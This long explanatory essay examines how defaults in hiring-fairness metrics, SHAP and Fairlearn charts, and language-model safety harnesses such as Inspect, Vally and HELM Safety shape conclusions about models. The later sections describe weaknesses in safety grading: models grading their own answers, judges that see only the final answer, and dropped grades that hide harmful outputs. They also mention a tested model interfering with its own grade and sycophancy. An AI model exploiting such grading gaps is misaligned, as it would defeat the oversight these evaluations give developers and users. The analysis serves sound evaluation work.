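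A cut-off score can also hide a gap between groups. Most hiring models score each applicant, and somebody decides what score counts as a pass. A firm could choose a cut-off at which groups A and B pass at similar rates, even though group A fills most of the top places. If recruiters then work down the ranking until they make an offer, few people in group B will get an interview.

Even honest developers have to guess who will apply when they test a model before launch, and a model that passes on applicants from New York may fail on those from Atlanta or Phoenix. A vendor therefore can't truthfully claim that a model "passes the four-fifths rule" in general, only that it passed on a particular dataset.

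Employers were aiming for the figure long before machine learning. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer had to prove that a hiring test was valid only if the test had adverse impact, and proving validity was expensive. Occupational psychologists who designed these tests therefore took the ratio into account. Raghavan and Kim object mainly to automating this process. The psychologists compared alternatives and weighed the ratio against other things, such as how well the test predicted performance. An algorithm that enforces the ratio returns one model, and the developer may never learn which alternatives it rejected or why the groups differed.

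This account of the incentives is persuasive, but neither article measures how often firms respond to them. Watkins and Chen say that data on how these toolkits affect communities do not yet exist.

Raghavan and Kim would keep comparisons of selection rates and add three checks: how accurate the model is overall, whether it is equally accurate for each group, and, for models that produce scores, whether the same score means the same thing in each group. If applicants who score 70 tend to do well in group A and badly in group B, the score is misleading for at least one group.

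Developers are well placed to run these checks because their training data normally records how people turned out, such as whether they stayed for two years. After launch, nobody can observe how rejected applicants would have performed, so an outside investigator often has to use selection rates instead. A toolkit with the investigator's test as its default leaves out the outcome data that its users have.

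### The present legal position

US disparate-impact law is still in force, but the federal government has largely stopped supporting it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion dated 9 June on the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, went further and concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional.

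The Office objected specifically to the rules on proving that a hiring test is valid and to those encouraging affirmative action, not to the number 0.8. It also argued for a much narrower reading of the law, under which an unequal outcome matters only if it points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives projected dates of November 2026 for the final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect, but notes that such dates are only estimates. The proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The federal government's personnel office also removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From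 Federal Hiring Regulations*. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department dropped its disparate-impact standard for schools the same month.

None of this repeals Title VII, so private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under it, and National Law Review notes that some states and cities are strengthening their own rules. Withdrawing the guidelines would mainly remove employers' official method for showing that a test is valid. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the law as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring. Burrows says the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. A ratio of selection rates can give someone reason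 to check this, but it doesn't measure how well the device matches the job.

The Justice Department's opinion may matter most to toolkit users for its view of remedies. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral step counts as intentional discrimination if the employer takes it to alter the racial balance. On that reasoning, an employer could break the law by rebuilding a model until the ratio reaches 0.8, a risk that a "pass" label doesn't show. Courts may reject this view, but until they settle the matter, a team can't assume that optimising for 0.8 is the legally cautious choice.

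A default can also outlast the reason for it. If the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, the threshold will stay in each package until a maintainer removes it, and in users' copied notebooks even longer.

### New York City's audit law

In New York City, a rule rather than a toolkit supplies the metric for certain automated hiring tools. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers who use these tools to obtain an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The city's rules require auditors to compute an "impact ratio" by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. This ratio is each category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category, so its comparison group is the one in the 1978 guidelines, not the 2015 definition.

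The rules set no pass mark, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaching this law. Raghavan and Kim point out that an employer who has completed the audit can still face a discrimination claim, so a good ratio doesn't give immunity. They think this is right, because firms would have more reason to manipulate an audit that protected them from being sued.

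For tools that produce scores, auditors compare the share of each category that scores above the median. This makes audits easier to compare, but few employers hire half of their applicants. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median but have very different chances of getting an interview, and an audit that followed the rules would not detect the difference.

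The public also learns nothing from a mandatory metric if employers don't publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants that hiring software was in use. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because many may not have used a tool that it covers, and employers have considerable discretion in deciding whether theirs counts. The law settles what auditors should calculate, but the public can learn little from so few published audits about hiring software in the city as a whole.

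### The case for a shared pass mark

Despite these faults, there is a reasonable case for a common pass mark. The California officials needed one because the people checking employers could not do the statistics. Software has made significance tests easy to run, so that reason is weaker now, but interpreting them still takes training. A practitioner who has to persuade a manager to delay a launch will probably find "this model fails the four-fifths test" more useful than a discussion of competing metrics.

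A pass mark fixed in advance also makes it harder to excuse a bad result. A team that sees a score of 0.78 before choosing its own threshold can easily justify setting it at 0.75. An outside standard, even an arbitrary one, prevents this, and it lets a regulator or a customer compare one model with another.

Failing the test can also lead to better models. Raghavan and Kim cite research showing that models with very similar accuracy can differ greatly in how unequal their outcomes are. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to search for the less unequal ones. A failed check can prompt that search, which may reduce inequality with little or no loss of accuracy.

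These benefits come mostly when a model fails the threshold. A ratio of 0.78 leads somebody to ask why group B does worse, and if there is a good explanation, the team has lost only some time. Most of the harm comes when a ratio of 0.82 leads a team to stop looking, even though the model may be inaccurate for one group or the test data may not resemble the people who will apply. The case for a shared threshold is therefore good for flagging low ratios but much weaker for labelling everything above 0.8 as fair.

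## How do default charts and dashboards affect judgment of a model?

Explanation packages usually produce charts for the user to interpret rather than a pass or fail result. This leaves more room for judgment, but the developers have already decided which numbers to plot and how to fit many thousands of them into one chart.

### How SHAP ranks features

SHAP's scores measure how far each input, or feature, moved one prediction up or down from the model's average prediction. If a model predicts 30 on average and 45 for one person, that person's scores add up to 15. A dataset with 10,000 people and 12 features produces 120,000 scores, which is too many to read individually.

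To give an overall picture, the package drops the minus signs from a feature's scores and averages them over every row of the training data:

importance of a feature = (|score on row 1| + |score on row 2| + … + |score on row n|) ÷ n

The package averages the absolute values of each feature's effects on the predictions, then draws a bar chart with the highest average at the top. Taking absolute values is sensible because a feature that raised half the predictions and lowered the other half by the same amount would otherwise average zero and look irrelevant.

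Averaging causes a different problem, which a made-up example with ten rows and two features shows.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on rows 1 and 2 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Score on rows 3 to 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute value (SHAP's default) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Median | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rows on which it matters more | 2 | 8 |

Feature A ranks first, yet B has more influence on eight of the ten predictions. Which feature should rank first depends on what the user wants to know, but every user gets the same chart. B is more useful for understanding what drives a typical prediction, while A is the better place to start looking for mistakes in the data, since such large scores on only two rows might come from a typing error.

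An average can also hide a feature that matters in only a few rows. A feature that scores 4.0 on one row in every hundred and 0 on the rest has a mean of only 0.04. If those rows are patients with a rare condition, their doctor would want to know about the feature.

### Other summaries give other rankings

In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), including SHAP's creator, Scott Lundberg, looked for this problem in real data. They trained a model on the Adult dataset, a widely used set of 1994 US census records, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They then ranked its features by SHAP's default and by three alternatives.

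An alternative to SHAP's default ranking by average score is to count how many people have a given feature among their three most influential. Capital gain, the profit from selling assets such as shares, ranked third by default but was in the top three for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours were in the top three for 34%, although their average score was lower (0.43, compared with 0.73 for capital gain). Capital gain is about 1.7 times as important as working hours by SHAP's default, and the count of people reverses that ratio.

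Another alternative is to rank features by range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest scores. Capital loss ranked eighth by default but second by range, because a few people in the data had extremely large losses. Those records might be genuine or erroneous, and a developer who saw only the default ranking would have little reason to check.

The last alternative, the typical range, runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a feature's scores, so a few odd records cannot dominate it. Okeson and colleagues trained a second model to predict the risk of death from health survey data. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range in that model, but only the white cell count had a large typical range. This suggests that the white cell count matters for a sizeable group of patients, while the red cell count's large range may come from outliers.

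None of the alternatives is clearly better than SHAP's default. A single unusual record can raise a feature's rank when features are ranked by range, and counting the top three rather than the top five is arbitrary, as Okeson and colleagues acknowledge. But using a different summary does change which features appear near the top.

### Developers who knew the faults

The same team has some evidence on whether developers stick with defaults. In the summer of 2020 they interviewed ten developers who had used explanation tools, nine of whom had used SHAP. All ten relied on the default type of ranking somewhere in their work, although the team had not designed the interviews to ask about it. The developers used it to check that a model depended on sensible features, to decide which features to examine more closely, and to explain the model to colleagues.

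Practitioners seem to have ranked features by average importance for practical reasons, even though they knew the method's limits. One developer called the ranking somewhat arbitrary, but thought that looking at something could at least show whether the model relied on reasonable features. Others knew that averaging understates the importance of features that are rare but very influential when they occur. SHAP can also plot every individual score for a feature, but a model may have hundreds of features, and few people have time to compare hundreds of plots.

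Ten interviews are too few to show how common the habit is. The team recruited some participants from its own institution and others who had blogged about or contributed to SHAP or InterpretML. The second group is probably keener on the packages than most users. The participants also described more than forty strategies between them, so they did not rely on the ranking alone. InterpretML builds its ranking in the same way, so switching packages would not have given them a different default. Still, these developers could have computed another summary in a few lines of code, and if they kept using the default, less experienced users seem unlikely to abandon it.

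### What happened when developers saw four rankings

Seven of the ten came back for a second study. Each first saw a notebook with SHAP's default ranking and plots of the individual scores. They explained what the model had learned and how they would debug it. They then saw a second notebook that added the three alternative rankings and reconsidered their answers.

With the first notebook, most participants described the model in terms of a few highly ranked features, and they tended to explore only three to five. With the second, they began to doubt what they had said, and one no longer knew which of the four charts to trust.

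With the extra rankings, three of the seven participants looked for features that ranked highly on every list and became more confident about those. Five, including two of those three, looked for disagreements between the lists. One of the five had named capital gain as influential after seeing the default ranking, then noticed that the lists disagreed about it and traced the disagreement to outliers. Another participant used the new rankings to find a group of patients with diastolic blood pressure below 20, probably because the values were missing or entered wrongly.

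Losing confidence is an improvement only if the first answers were too confident. The capital gain case suggests that some were, but the team compared people's answers before and after and did not mark them right or wrong. Everyone also saw the default ranking first, so some of the drop in confidence might come from answering the same questions twice.

The first notebook already included the plots of individual scores, and a careful reader could have worked out from them much of what the new rankings showed. Okeson and colleagues concluded that this information was not prominent enough to prevent overconfidence. If so, adding more detail further down the page does little to correct the impression the main chart gives.

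Participants worried most about time. One said that people in industry are often short of time and could easily skip the extra rankings. The participants had spent less than an hour with unfamiliar charts, though, and might get faster with practice.

### Errors in plain view

The default ranking can mislead people by leaving something out. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied whether people notice problems that the charts do show. They watched 11 data scientists work through a notebook containing an altered version of the Adult data, a trained model and one of two explanation packages.

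Five participants used SHAP, and the other six used InterpretML's version of a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. A chart of those contributions shows directly how the model works, whereas SHAP's scores summarise a model that is too complex to read.

The team tested six issues that data scientists had described in earlier interviews. They built four into the data and posed the other two as questions.

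| Issue | Form | Spotted by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of high earners given the average age, 38, as if to fill in missing values | Data | 4 |
| Three different names for federal employment | Data | 1 |
| Education recorded twice, as two features | Data | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | Data | 3 |
| Would a model trained on 1994 data work today? | Question | 10 |
| How could the model improve, judging from 20 wrong predictions? | Question | 8 |

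Kaur and colleagues report that participants spotted an average of 2.5 of the six issues, though the counts for each issue imply 2.6. They marked generously, counting any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a wish for more testing, as spotting the issue.

The average also overstates how well the participants did. The two questions prompted them to express doubt, and most did. The counts for the four flaws in the data add up to 11, an average of one per person, even though the notebook included questions about every affected feature.

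The charts showed the jump in the model's predictions at age 38 that the altered ages had caused, but seven of the 11 participants raised no concern. One participant using a GAM noticed that 38 had the strongest positive influence on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A different default chart would not have helped this person, who had seen the evidence and rationalized it.

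Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. This does not directly contradict the low score for finding errors, since they were rating only their understanding. The combination is still worrying, because people who feel they understand a chart have little reason to keep looking.

Some participants trusted the packages because they were popular or publicly available. One admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values but said, "I figure they were showing SHAP values for a reason." People who treat a default as advice reason similarly. Two others underused the tools because the explanations lacked the content or clarity they expected.

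Everyone in this exercise had charts, so it cannot show that the charts made anybody worse at finding errors. A group with only the data and the model might have found fewer errors.

### What random assignment shows

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data, models and packages, and randomly assigned each person to one package. People who got the GAM read the charts more accurately, felt more confident that they understood them and found the work less demanding than people who got SHAP.

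Unlike in the brain-imaging survey, participants were randomly assigned an explanation package, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the result. It is good evidence that the package a person receives can affect how well they read its output.

The survey is much weaker evidence about any particular default. The two packages explained different models, because running SHAP on a GAM would have taken too much computing. The models were about equally accurate (0.907 and 0.904), but they may have learned different patterns, and some patterns are easier to read from a chart than others. The charts and tutorials also differed. The survey had no group without a package, so it cannot show whether using either package is better than using none.

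On each of three kinds of chart, fewer than 6% of respondents accurately described the axis showing the scores, and about half did not understand it at all. Many of the rest repeated the axis label, which might reflect haste in a long survey rather than confusion. Respondents who said they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49).

### Scrambled charts

The survey's second random assignment comes closer to testing a chart alone, because the package and the model stayed the same. About half of the respondents saw the real charts. The rest saw charts on which the team had rearranged the feature names so that the least influential features appeared most important and vice versa.

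People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so respondents paid some attention to what the charts showed. GAM users reacted more strongly than SHAP users. But the scrambling made no detectable difference to how ready respondents thought the model was for deployment, or how many mentioned a suspicion about it. Across the survey, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not.

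Kaur and colleagues attribute the high ratings mostly to intuition, and to people feeling reassured simply because there were charts. A more charitable explanation is that respondents gave more weight to other evidence. Scrambling the labels did not change the model, and one respondent was willing to deploy it because its performance numbers seemed good. But another opposed deployment because there was no overall test score, so probably few respondents had firm evidence of this kind. The decision was also hypothetical, and comparing two groups of roughly 100 people can miss a small difference.

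The misleading chart changed what people believed about a model, but there is no evidence here that it changed what they would do, which limits how much influence we should attribute to a default chart.

Respondents with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. This fits the fairness interviews, in which novices were the most likely to take a toolkit at face value. However, the team had not planned this analysis in advance, and some experienced respondents still relied on intuition and looked at the explanations only superficially.

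### Fairlearn's dashboard and the people who liked it

A dashboard puts several charts on one screen, often for people who did not build the model. Microsoft's *Fairlearn* (2020), the white paper that introduced the toolkit, describes an interactive dashboard and a set of algorithms for reducing unfairness as the toolkit's two main components. Users could compare groups' results from one model or compare several models, according to *Assessment*, a page of the Fairlearn user guide.

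Deng and colleagues report that six of the 11 practitioners in the tutoring exercise commented on how useful the dashboard's charts were. One had felt uneasy because they could not see what the toolkit was doing to the data, but felt more comfortable about using Fairlearn after seeing the dashboard.

That reaction is useful if it leads a practitioner to run a fairness check they would otherwise have skipped, but harmful if the feeling of seeing inside the toolkit replaces checking the result. One data scientist observed by Kaur and colleagues described an explanation package as very transparent and trusted it more for that reason. Deng and colleagues did not test whether the dashboard helped anyone judge a model better, so their interviews show only that people liked it.

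Practitioners also wanted something to show their managers. One said leaders would need compelling visualizations before they adopted a toolkit. Another thought the dashboard was more helpful than a notebook from a business standpoint. A dashboard suits managers because they can read it without knowing Python or much about fairness metrics. Managers' interest matters because 22 of the 24 survey respondents who answered the question said stakeholder demand influences whether they test for fairness. One respondent wanted toolkits to produce reports for colleagues and scorecards for customers and investors.

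A dashboard's defaults can also affect the managers who are shown it. A manager who receives a screenshot cannot switch to another metric, as a practitioner can, and may not realise that anybody chose the one shown. If the practitioner kept the default view, the toolkit's developer has in effect decided what the manager sees. This is a plausible risk rather than a finding, because neither Deng's team nor Kaur's studied how charts were used in meetings where models were approved.

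Microsoft now offers a scorecard that gives managers a more active part in judging a model. *Share Responsible AI insights using the Responsible AI scorecard (preview)* explains that a manager can give the data science team target values for accuracy and fairness. The team then generates a scorecard showing whether the model meets them, which can inform the decision to deploy. A target chosen carefully for one model is easier to defend than a borrowed 0.8, but a manager with no settled view may well ask for 0.8 anyway.

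### Why Fairlearn dropped the dashboard

Fairlearn's developers announced that the dashboard would move to a separate package after version 0.5.0. In the version 0.7.0 release notes, they recorded its removal and directed users to the library's plotting functions. Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* explains that the dashboard moved to Microsoft under the name FairnessDashboard, and that ordinary plots provide some of what it did. The answer gives no reason for the move.

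The project adopted neutral governance in 2021, the year it removed the dashboard, according to Fairlearn's *About Us*. In May of that year, its priorities included closer compatibility with scikit-learn, which many of its users already knew. The most likely explanation for the removal is that Microsoft kept the interactive product while the community concentrated on the Python library. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the developers removed the dashboard because it misled people.

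The move changed what users see first. Fairlearn's main assessment tool is now `MetricFrame`, which Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) describe in *Fairlearn*. The user supplies the true outcomes, the model's predictions, each person's group and at least one metric. `MetricFrame` returns each metric's value for each group, and the user can then plot the values or compare them as differences or ratios. Another function draws a scatter plot of several models, with performance on one axis and fairness on the other.

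A `MetricFrame` user therefore has to name a metric before seeing any result. They may choose it without much thought, because users who copy code from an example notebook also copy its metric. Weerts and colleagues try to set each example notebook in a realistic situation where people could be harmed. This helps users who read the text more than those who copy only the code. Managers who don't write code have also lost a view they could explore themselves, unless their company uses Microsoft's version.

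### A dashboard that asks for the user's own ranking

Some newer dashboards are for people with no AI expertise. *I think this is fair* (2025) presents a prototype that displays a table of applicants, with each person's details, the true outcome and the model's prediction. Other panels show how the model performs, how the features relate to one another and which features influence the model most. Users can tick features, drag them into their preferred order and pair them with fairness metrics.

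Unlike SHAP, which gives users a finished ranking, this prototype has users rank features themselves. But a chart of the model's most influential features is on the same screen and may affect their rankings. Users with no firm view might copy its order or assume that a feature missing from it doesn't matter for fairness. Researchers could test this by randomly hiding the chart from half of the users and comparing the two groups' rankings.

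## What do safety test harnesses for language models set in advance?

A fairness toolkit computes metrics from predictions a model has already made. A safety test harness also has to collect the model's answers, so its developers choose how the test runs as well as how to score it. Inspect, the harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a useful example because its developers document most of its default behavior.

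Suppose a bank wants to know whether a language model would help fraudsters. One item in its test is a prompt to write a message that impersonates the bank and asks a customer for their password. The safe response is to refuse.

### From the test item to the answer

Inspect has no default test. Users write their own or pick one of the more than 200 ready-made tests that UK AISI advertises. Every item in the test runs unless the user sets a limit.

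The next step is the solver, Inspect's name for the code that gets an answer from the model. The default solver in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.solver* is `generate()`, which sends the item's text to the model and collects the reply. It adds no prompt template and no system prompt, which is the standing instructions a company usually gives its chatbot before any customer types anything. The bank's chatbot would almost certainly have a system prompt, perhaps telling it never to write messages in the bank's name. The default test therefore measures the model without a system prompt, which could be more or less safe than the bank's product.

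Sampling settings control how the model generates text. The best known is temperature, which sets how random the wording is. Others limit the length of the answer or set how much the model reasons before answering. If the user leaves these blank, the company that provides the model sets them. The default length limit depends on the model, and the default reasoning effort varies by provider and model, so two models tested "at default settings" may have run under quite different conditions. A provider can also change its defaults without any change to Inspect.

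There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Many of a provider's customers presumably keep its settings too, so the test resembles ordinary use.

Some tests give the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line. `generate()` then lets the model keep calling tools until it stops or reaches a limit. For longer tasks, Inspect offers a scaffold called `react()`. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, `react()` supplies a basic prompt and allows only one attempt. The prompt text in UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* tells the model to reason before acting and to describe which tools it will use. If a test measures whether a model can carry out a harmful task, allowing one attempt could make the model look safer than it is, because a criminal could try again.

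### Which model grades the answer

The bank now has an answer and needs a grade. Inspect can search the answer for particular words, but a refusal can take many forms, so tests like this one often use a judge. UK AISI's *Model Grading* sets out how the scorer `model_graded_qa()` chooses it:

1. If the code names a judge, Inspect uses that model.
2. Otherwise, Inspect uses the model that somebody has assigned to the "grader" role, for example on the command line.
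3. If nobody has assigned one, the model under test grades its own answers.

If a user keeps the default settings, the model therefore grades its own answers. In the bank's test, the model that wrote the fraudulent message would also grade whether it was acceptable. If the model failed to detect the fraud when answering, it could easily fail again when grading.

The first example in UK AISI's guide to Inspect calls `model_graded_qa()` without naming a judge. Users of fairness toolkits often copied example code, and anyone who does the same here will have the tested model grade its own answers unless they assign the judge role separately. This is less worrying in the example itself, because each problem comes with a reference answer and the judge only has to compare two texts. Safety tests often have no reference answer, so their results depend more on the judge's assessment.

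The fallback probably exists for convenience. UK AISI's *Configurability Standard for inspect_evals tasks* requires every test in Inspect Evals, Inspect's companion collection, to run with a short command that names only the model under test. If a test run this way needs a judge, that model is the obvious candidate. The standard also discourages hardcoding a judge, so that users can substitute their own.

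Test authors can avoid self-grading without hardcoding the grader. An example in UK AISI's *Task Configuration* looks up the "grader" role and uses GPT-4o if no model is assigned to it. The default grader therefore depends on the individual test as well as on Inspect, and a user has to read the test's code or documentation to find out which model it is.

Since 16 August 2026, according to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), test authors have also been able to make the role compulsory. If they write `ModelRole("grader", required=True)`, Inspect raises an error when nobody has assigned a judge. This is not the default, so it protects only the users of tests whose authors know about it. It also prevents the test from running with the short command. The standard allows required settings only when they are essential, but the choice of judge in a safety test arguably is.

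### What the judge reads

By default, the judge receives the original item, the model's final answer and a criterion, but not the rest of the conversation. This makes no difference when the model answers a single question, but it could matter a great deal for an agent, a model that works through a task with tools. If an agent opened customers' private files and then ended with a refusal, the judge would see the refusal but not the file access. Setting `include_history` to true gives the judge the full conversation.

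The criterion comes from a field in the test data called `target`. If the author leaves it blank, the judge must still decide whether the answer meets the criterion, but the default template doesn't contain one. The judge might then mark the fraudulent message as correct because it is well written. For tests of behaviour, UK AISI advises authors to write the criterion into the template. Its example is a test for sycophancy, in which a model reinforces a user's mistaken belief instead of correcting it.

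The default instructions tell the judge to reason step by step and finish with C for correct or I for incorrect. Partial credit is off by default, so if a model declines to write the bank message but gives general tips, the judge has to mark the whole answer as correct or incorrect.

The judge also runs at its provider's sampling settings. UK AISI warns that this often means a temperature of about 1.0 and no fixed random seed, so borderline answers can get different grades on different runs. Users can set the temperature to zero if the model allows it. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, for example, they also have to turn off reasoning, which may make it a worse judge.

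By default, Inspect puts a fresh random code on the markers around each part of the judge's prompt. This makes it harder for the model under test to interfere with its own grade, but it also means the judge never receives exactly the same prompt twice, so grading saved answers again may not reproduce the original grades.

### Answers that get no grade

Sometimes a judge's output contains no readable grade. Inspect doesn't ask again. It records the answer as unscored and leaves it out of the average. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four answers: one correct, one incorrect, one on which the scoring code failed and one with an unreadable grade. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, because only the first two count. (The user must have told Inspect to continue after errors, since by default it stops at the first one.)

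Leaving out ungraded answers can distort the result of a safety test, because those answers may not be a random sample. UK AISI notes that a judge can itself refuse a request, and it seems more likely to refuse when the text is dangerous. Suppose a model gives 90 safe answers and ten harmful ones, and the judge returns no grade for eight of the harmful ones. Inspect would count two harmful answers out of 92, a harmful-response rate of about 2%, when the true rate is 10%.

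Inspect records the number of unscored items, so a careful reader could notice that eight are missing. Missing grades are harder to notice when the test runs each item several times. If an item gets a grade on one run but not on another, the default average uses only the graded run, and the summary does not count the item as unscored.

Scorers that look for a text pattern treat missing output differently from scorers that use a judge. If the pattern is absent, UK AISI counts the answer as incorrect. The reasoning seems to be that the model under test should be penalised for its own mistakes but not for the judge's. This works well for a maths test, but in a safety test that asks for an option letter, a model that declines to choose gets the same mark as one that chooses badly.

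### From grades to one number

UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains that Inspect combines grades first across repeated runs of each item, using the mean by default, and then across items. Most scorers report accuracy and its standard error.

Averaging can make an occasional failure look small. If a model refuses the bank request in four runs out of five, its average score on that item is 0.8. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists an alternative, `pass_k`, which estimates the probability that the model will succeed on all *k* attempts. With *k* set to five, the same model scores 0. A bank that cares whether the model ever writes the message would probably prefer `pass_k`, but it has to select that metric explicitly.

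Inspect sets no pass mark for the test as a whole, so the bank must decide whether an accuracy of 0.95 is good enough. Inspect does select a headline number to show in the list of results and on the progress display. By default, this is the first metric of the first score. UK AISI says this is usually right, but not when, for example, a quick sanity check runs before the main scorer.

### How much work it takes to change a default

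A user can change the judge, the temperature or the solver with a few words on the command line. Replacing the test items, the scorer or the metrics requires Python code, according to UK AISI, unless the test's author has added an option for it. So somebody running a ready-made test can easily swap the judge, but usually has to write code to show the judge the whole conversation. The choice of judge is also more visible, since users may not know that the judge reads only part of the conversation.

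Teams can add their own defaults. Inspect automatically reads a settings file named `.env` from the current folder or one above it. If a colleague has set a temperature there, it applies to everyone who works in that folder, and a newcomer may mistake it for Inspect's own default.

### How Inspect's defaults changed in 2026

Between July and October 2026, Inspect went from version 0.3.245 to 0.3.287. UK AISI records several changes to how judges' grades count:

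- On 8 July, answers with unreadable grades became unscored. Inspect had previously counted them as incorrect.
- On 16 August, Inspect stopped using an earlier grade from the judge's reasoning when the final grade was a letter the instructions had not offered. These answers also became unscored.
- On 2 September, panels of several judges began to need a strict majority. Before that, the most common grade won, and the order in which the user had listed the judges broke ties.
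- On 29 September, the developers fixed a bug that could make the wrong model grade the answers when a user tested several models at once with the grader role turned off.

These all look like improvements, but a bank that ran the same test in June and October could get different results from identical answers and judge output. In the earlier example, all ten harmful answers would have counted as incorrect under the rule before July, giving the true rate of 10%. The result would have been right only by luck, because the old rule also penalised models for safe answers that the judge failed to grade.

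Improvements to one package don't automatically reach others that borrowed from it. Vitals, a package for the R programming language, took its default grading template from an earlier version of Inspect. The tidyverse documentation for vitals gives a default pattern that accepts a C followed by any other text, so vitals would apparently read the garbled grade "CI" as correct. Inspect has left such grades unscored since September.

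### Other harnesses compared

Harnesses differ most in how much they leave to the user. Promptfoo tests applications built on language models, and its *About the Grader* describes its judge. Microsoft's *Grader* covers the judge in Vally, a tool for testing agents. HELM Safety is a fixed collection of safety tests from Stanford University. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran it on 26 small language models in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. The non-profit EleutherAI makes lm-evaluation-harness, which covers many kinds of test besides safety. Its defaults appear in *Scoring and Metrics*.

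The table shows the defaults in each harness's documentation in late 2026, except for HELM Safety, where it shows the settings in the 2026 study.

| Harness | Tests | Judge | Pass mark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect 0.3.287 (31 October 2026) | User picks or writes them | The model under test, if nobody names another | None for the whole test | Accuracy and standard error |
| Promptfoo | Prompts to suit the application's stated purpose | GPT-5 | Judge decides whether the answer fits the stated purpose | Pass or fail, and 0 to 1, for each answer |
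| Microsoft's Vally | User writes them | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 1 to 5, converted to the 0 to 1 scale |
| HELM Safety 1.0 | Fixed, including AirBench, HarmBench, Simple Safety Tests and BBQ | GPT-4o, May 2024 version (BBQ is multiple choice and needs none) | None | Mean of 0 (harmful), 0.5 (unclear) and 1 (safe); accuracy for BBQ |
| lm-evaluation-harness | User picks them | None | None | Accuracy for multiple choice; no default for written answers |

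Vally's default instructions tell the judge to rate task completion, correctness and quality, but not safety. An agent that wrote the bank message fluently could score 5 out of 5, so a team that wants to test safety has to write its own instructions.

Vally's pass mark is also unclear. Microsoft equates the pass mark of 0.5 with about 3 on the five-point scale, but its sample output converts 4.2 out of 5 to 0.84. By that conversion, the pass mark would be 2.5. An agent that scored 2.8 would fail if the pass mark is 3 but pass if it is 2.5.

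Promptfoo's verdicts depend on how well the user describes the application. According to Promptfoo, wrong verdicts are commonly caused by the judge having too little information about it. A single setting controls both the model that writes the test prompts and the model that grades the answers, so a team that switches to a local model to save money or protect its data will change both unless it sets them separately.

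HELM Safety's middle score of 0.5 means different things in different tests. Shaik and colleagues explain that in HarmBench it means the model neither complied nor clearly refused, while in Simple Safety Tests it means the answer might be unsafe. Because the scores are then averaged, a model that refuses half of the requests and complies with the rest scores 0.5, and so does a model that answers every request with gibberish.

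The harnesses also handle judge failures differently. Inspect leaves an answer out if the judge's grade is unreadable. Vally retries a failed call up to twice and then scores the answer 0, so an outage at the judge's provider can make an agent look worse. If Promptfoo can't parse the judge's output, it reports an error, separate from passes and fails.

Not every developer supplies a default judge. OpenAI's label grader uses a model as the judge to sort answers into categories, and its specification marks neither the judge nor the list of passing labels as optional. The user apparently has to choose both before the test will run.

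### Which of these defaults are new

Several of these defaults resemble those in fairness toolkits. Vally's 0.5 is a preset pass mark, like the four-fifths figure. Inspect's headline metric makes one number more prominent than the rest, as SHAP's default ranking does with features. Inspect's first example serves the same purpose as the example notebook.

lm-evaluation-harness scores multiple-choice tests automatically, but users must specify a metric for written answers, and the built-in scorers listed in *lm_eval.scorers* don't include a judge. A hurried team might turn a safety test into multiple choice to get a ready-made score, much as some practitioners recast the tutoring problem as classification. The team would then learn which option the model picks, but not what it would write.

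The judge is the main novelty. Unlike the ratio of two selection rates, which comes out the same every time, a judge's verdict can be wrong, so somebody has to measure how often judges make mistakes. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* describes how developers of PyRIT, another Microsoft safety toolkit, do this by comparing judges' verdicts with human labels. Inspect can calculate how well several judges agree, but only if the user requests it, and judges that agree can all be wrong.

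Judges also change over time, so developers have to choose whether to fix the version they use. HELM Safety's judge is a specific dated version of GPT-4o, which makes results from different years easier to compare, but that version is now more than two years old and its provider could withdraw it. Promptfoo's documentation lists GPT-5 without a version date, and a provider can move that name to a newer version. If the judge improves, a model's score can change even though its answers haven't.

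If no judge is named, Inspect falls back on having each model grade its own answers, so the judge changes with the model under test. Suppose the bank compares two models this way, and they score 95% and 90%. The second model may be less safe, or it may grade itself more strictly. Using one judge for both models would remove that ambiguity, although the judge could still favour one model's style of answer.

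## How far do those settings move a measured safety result?

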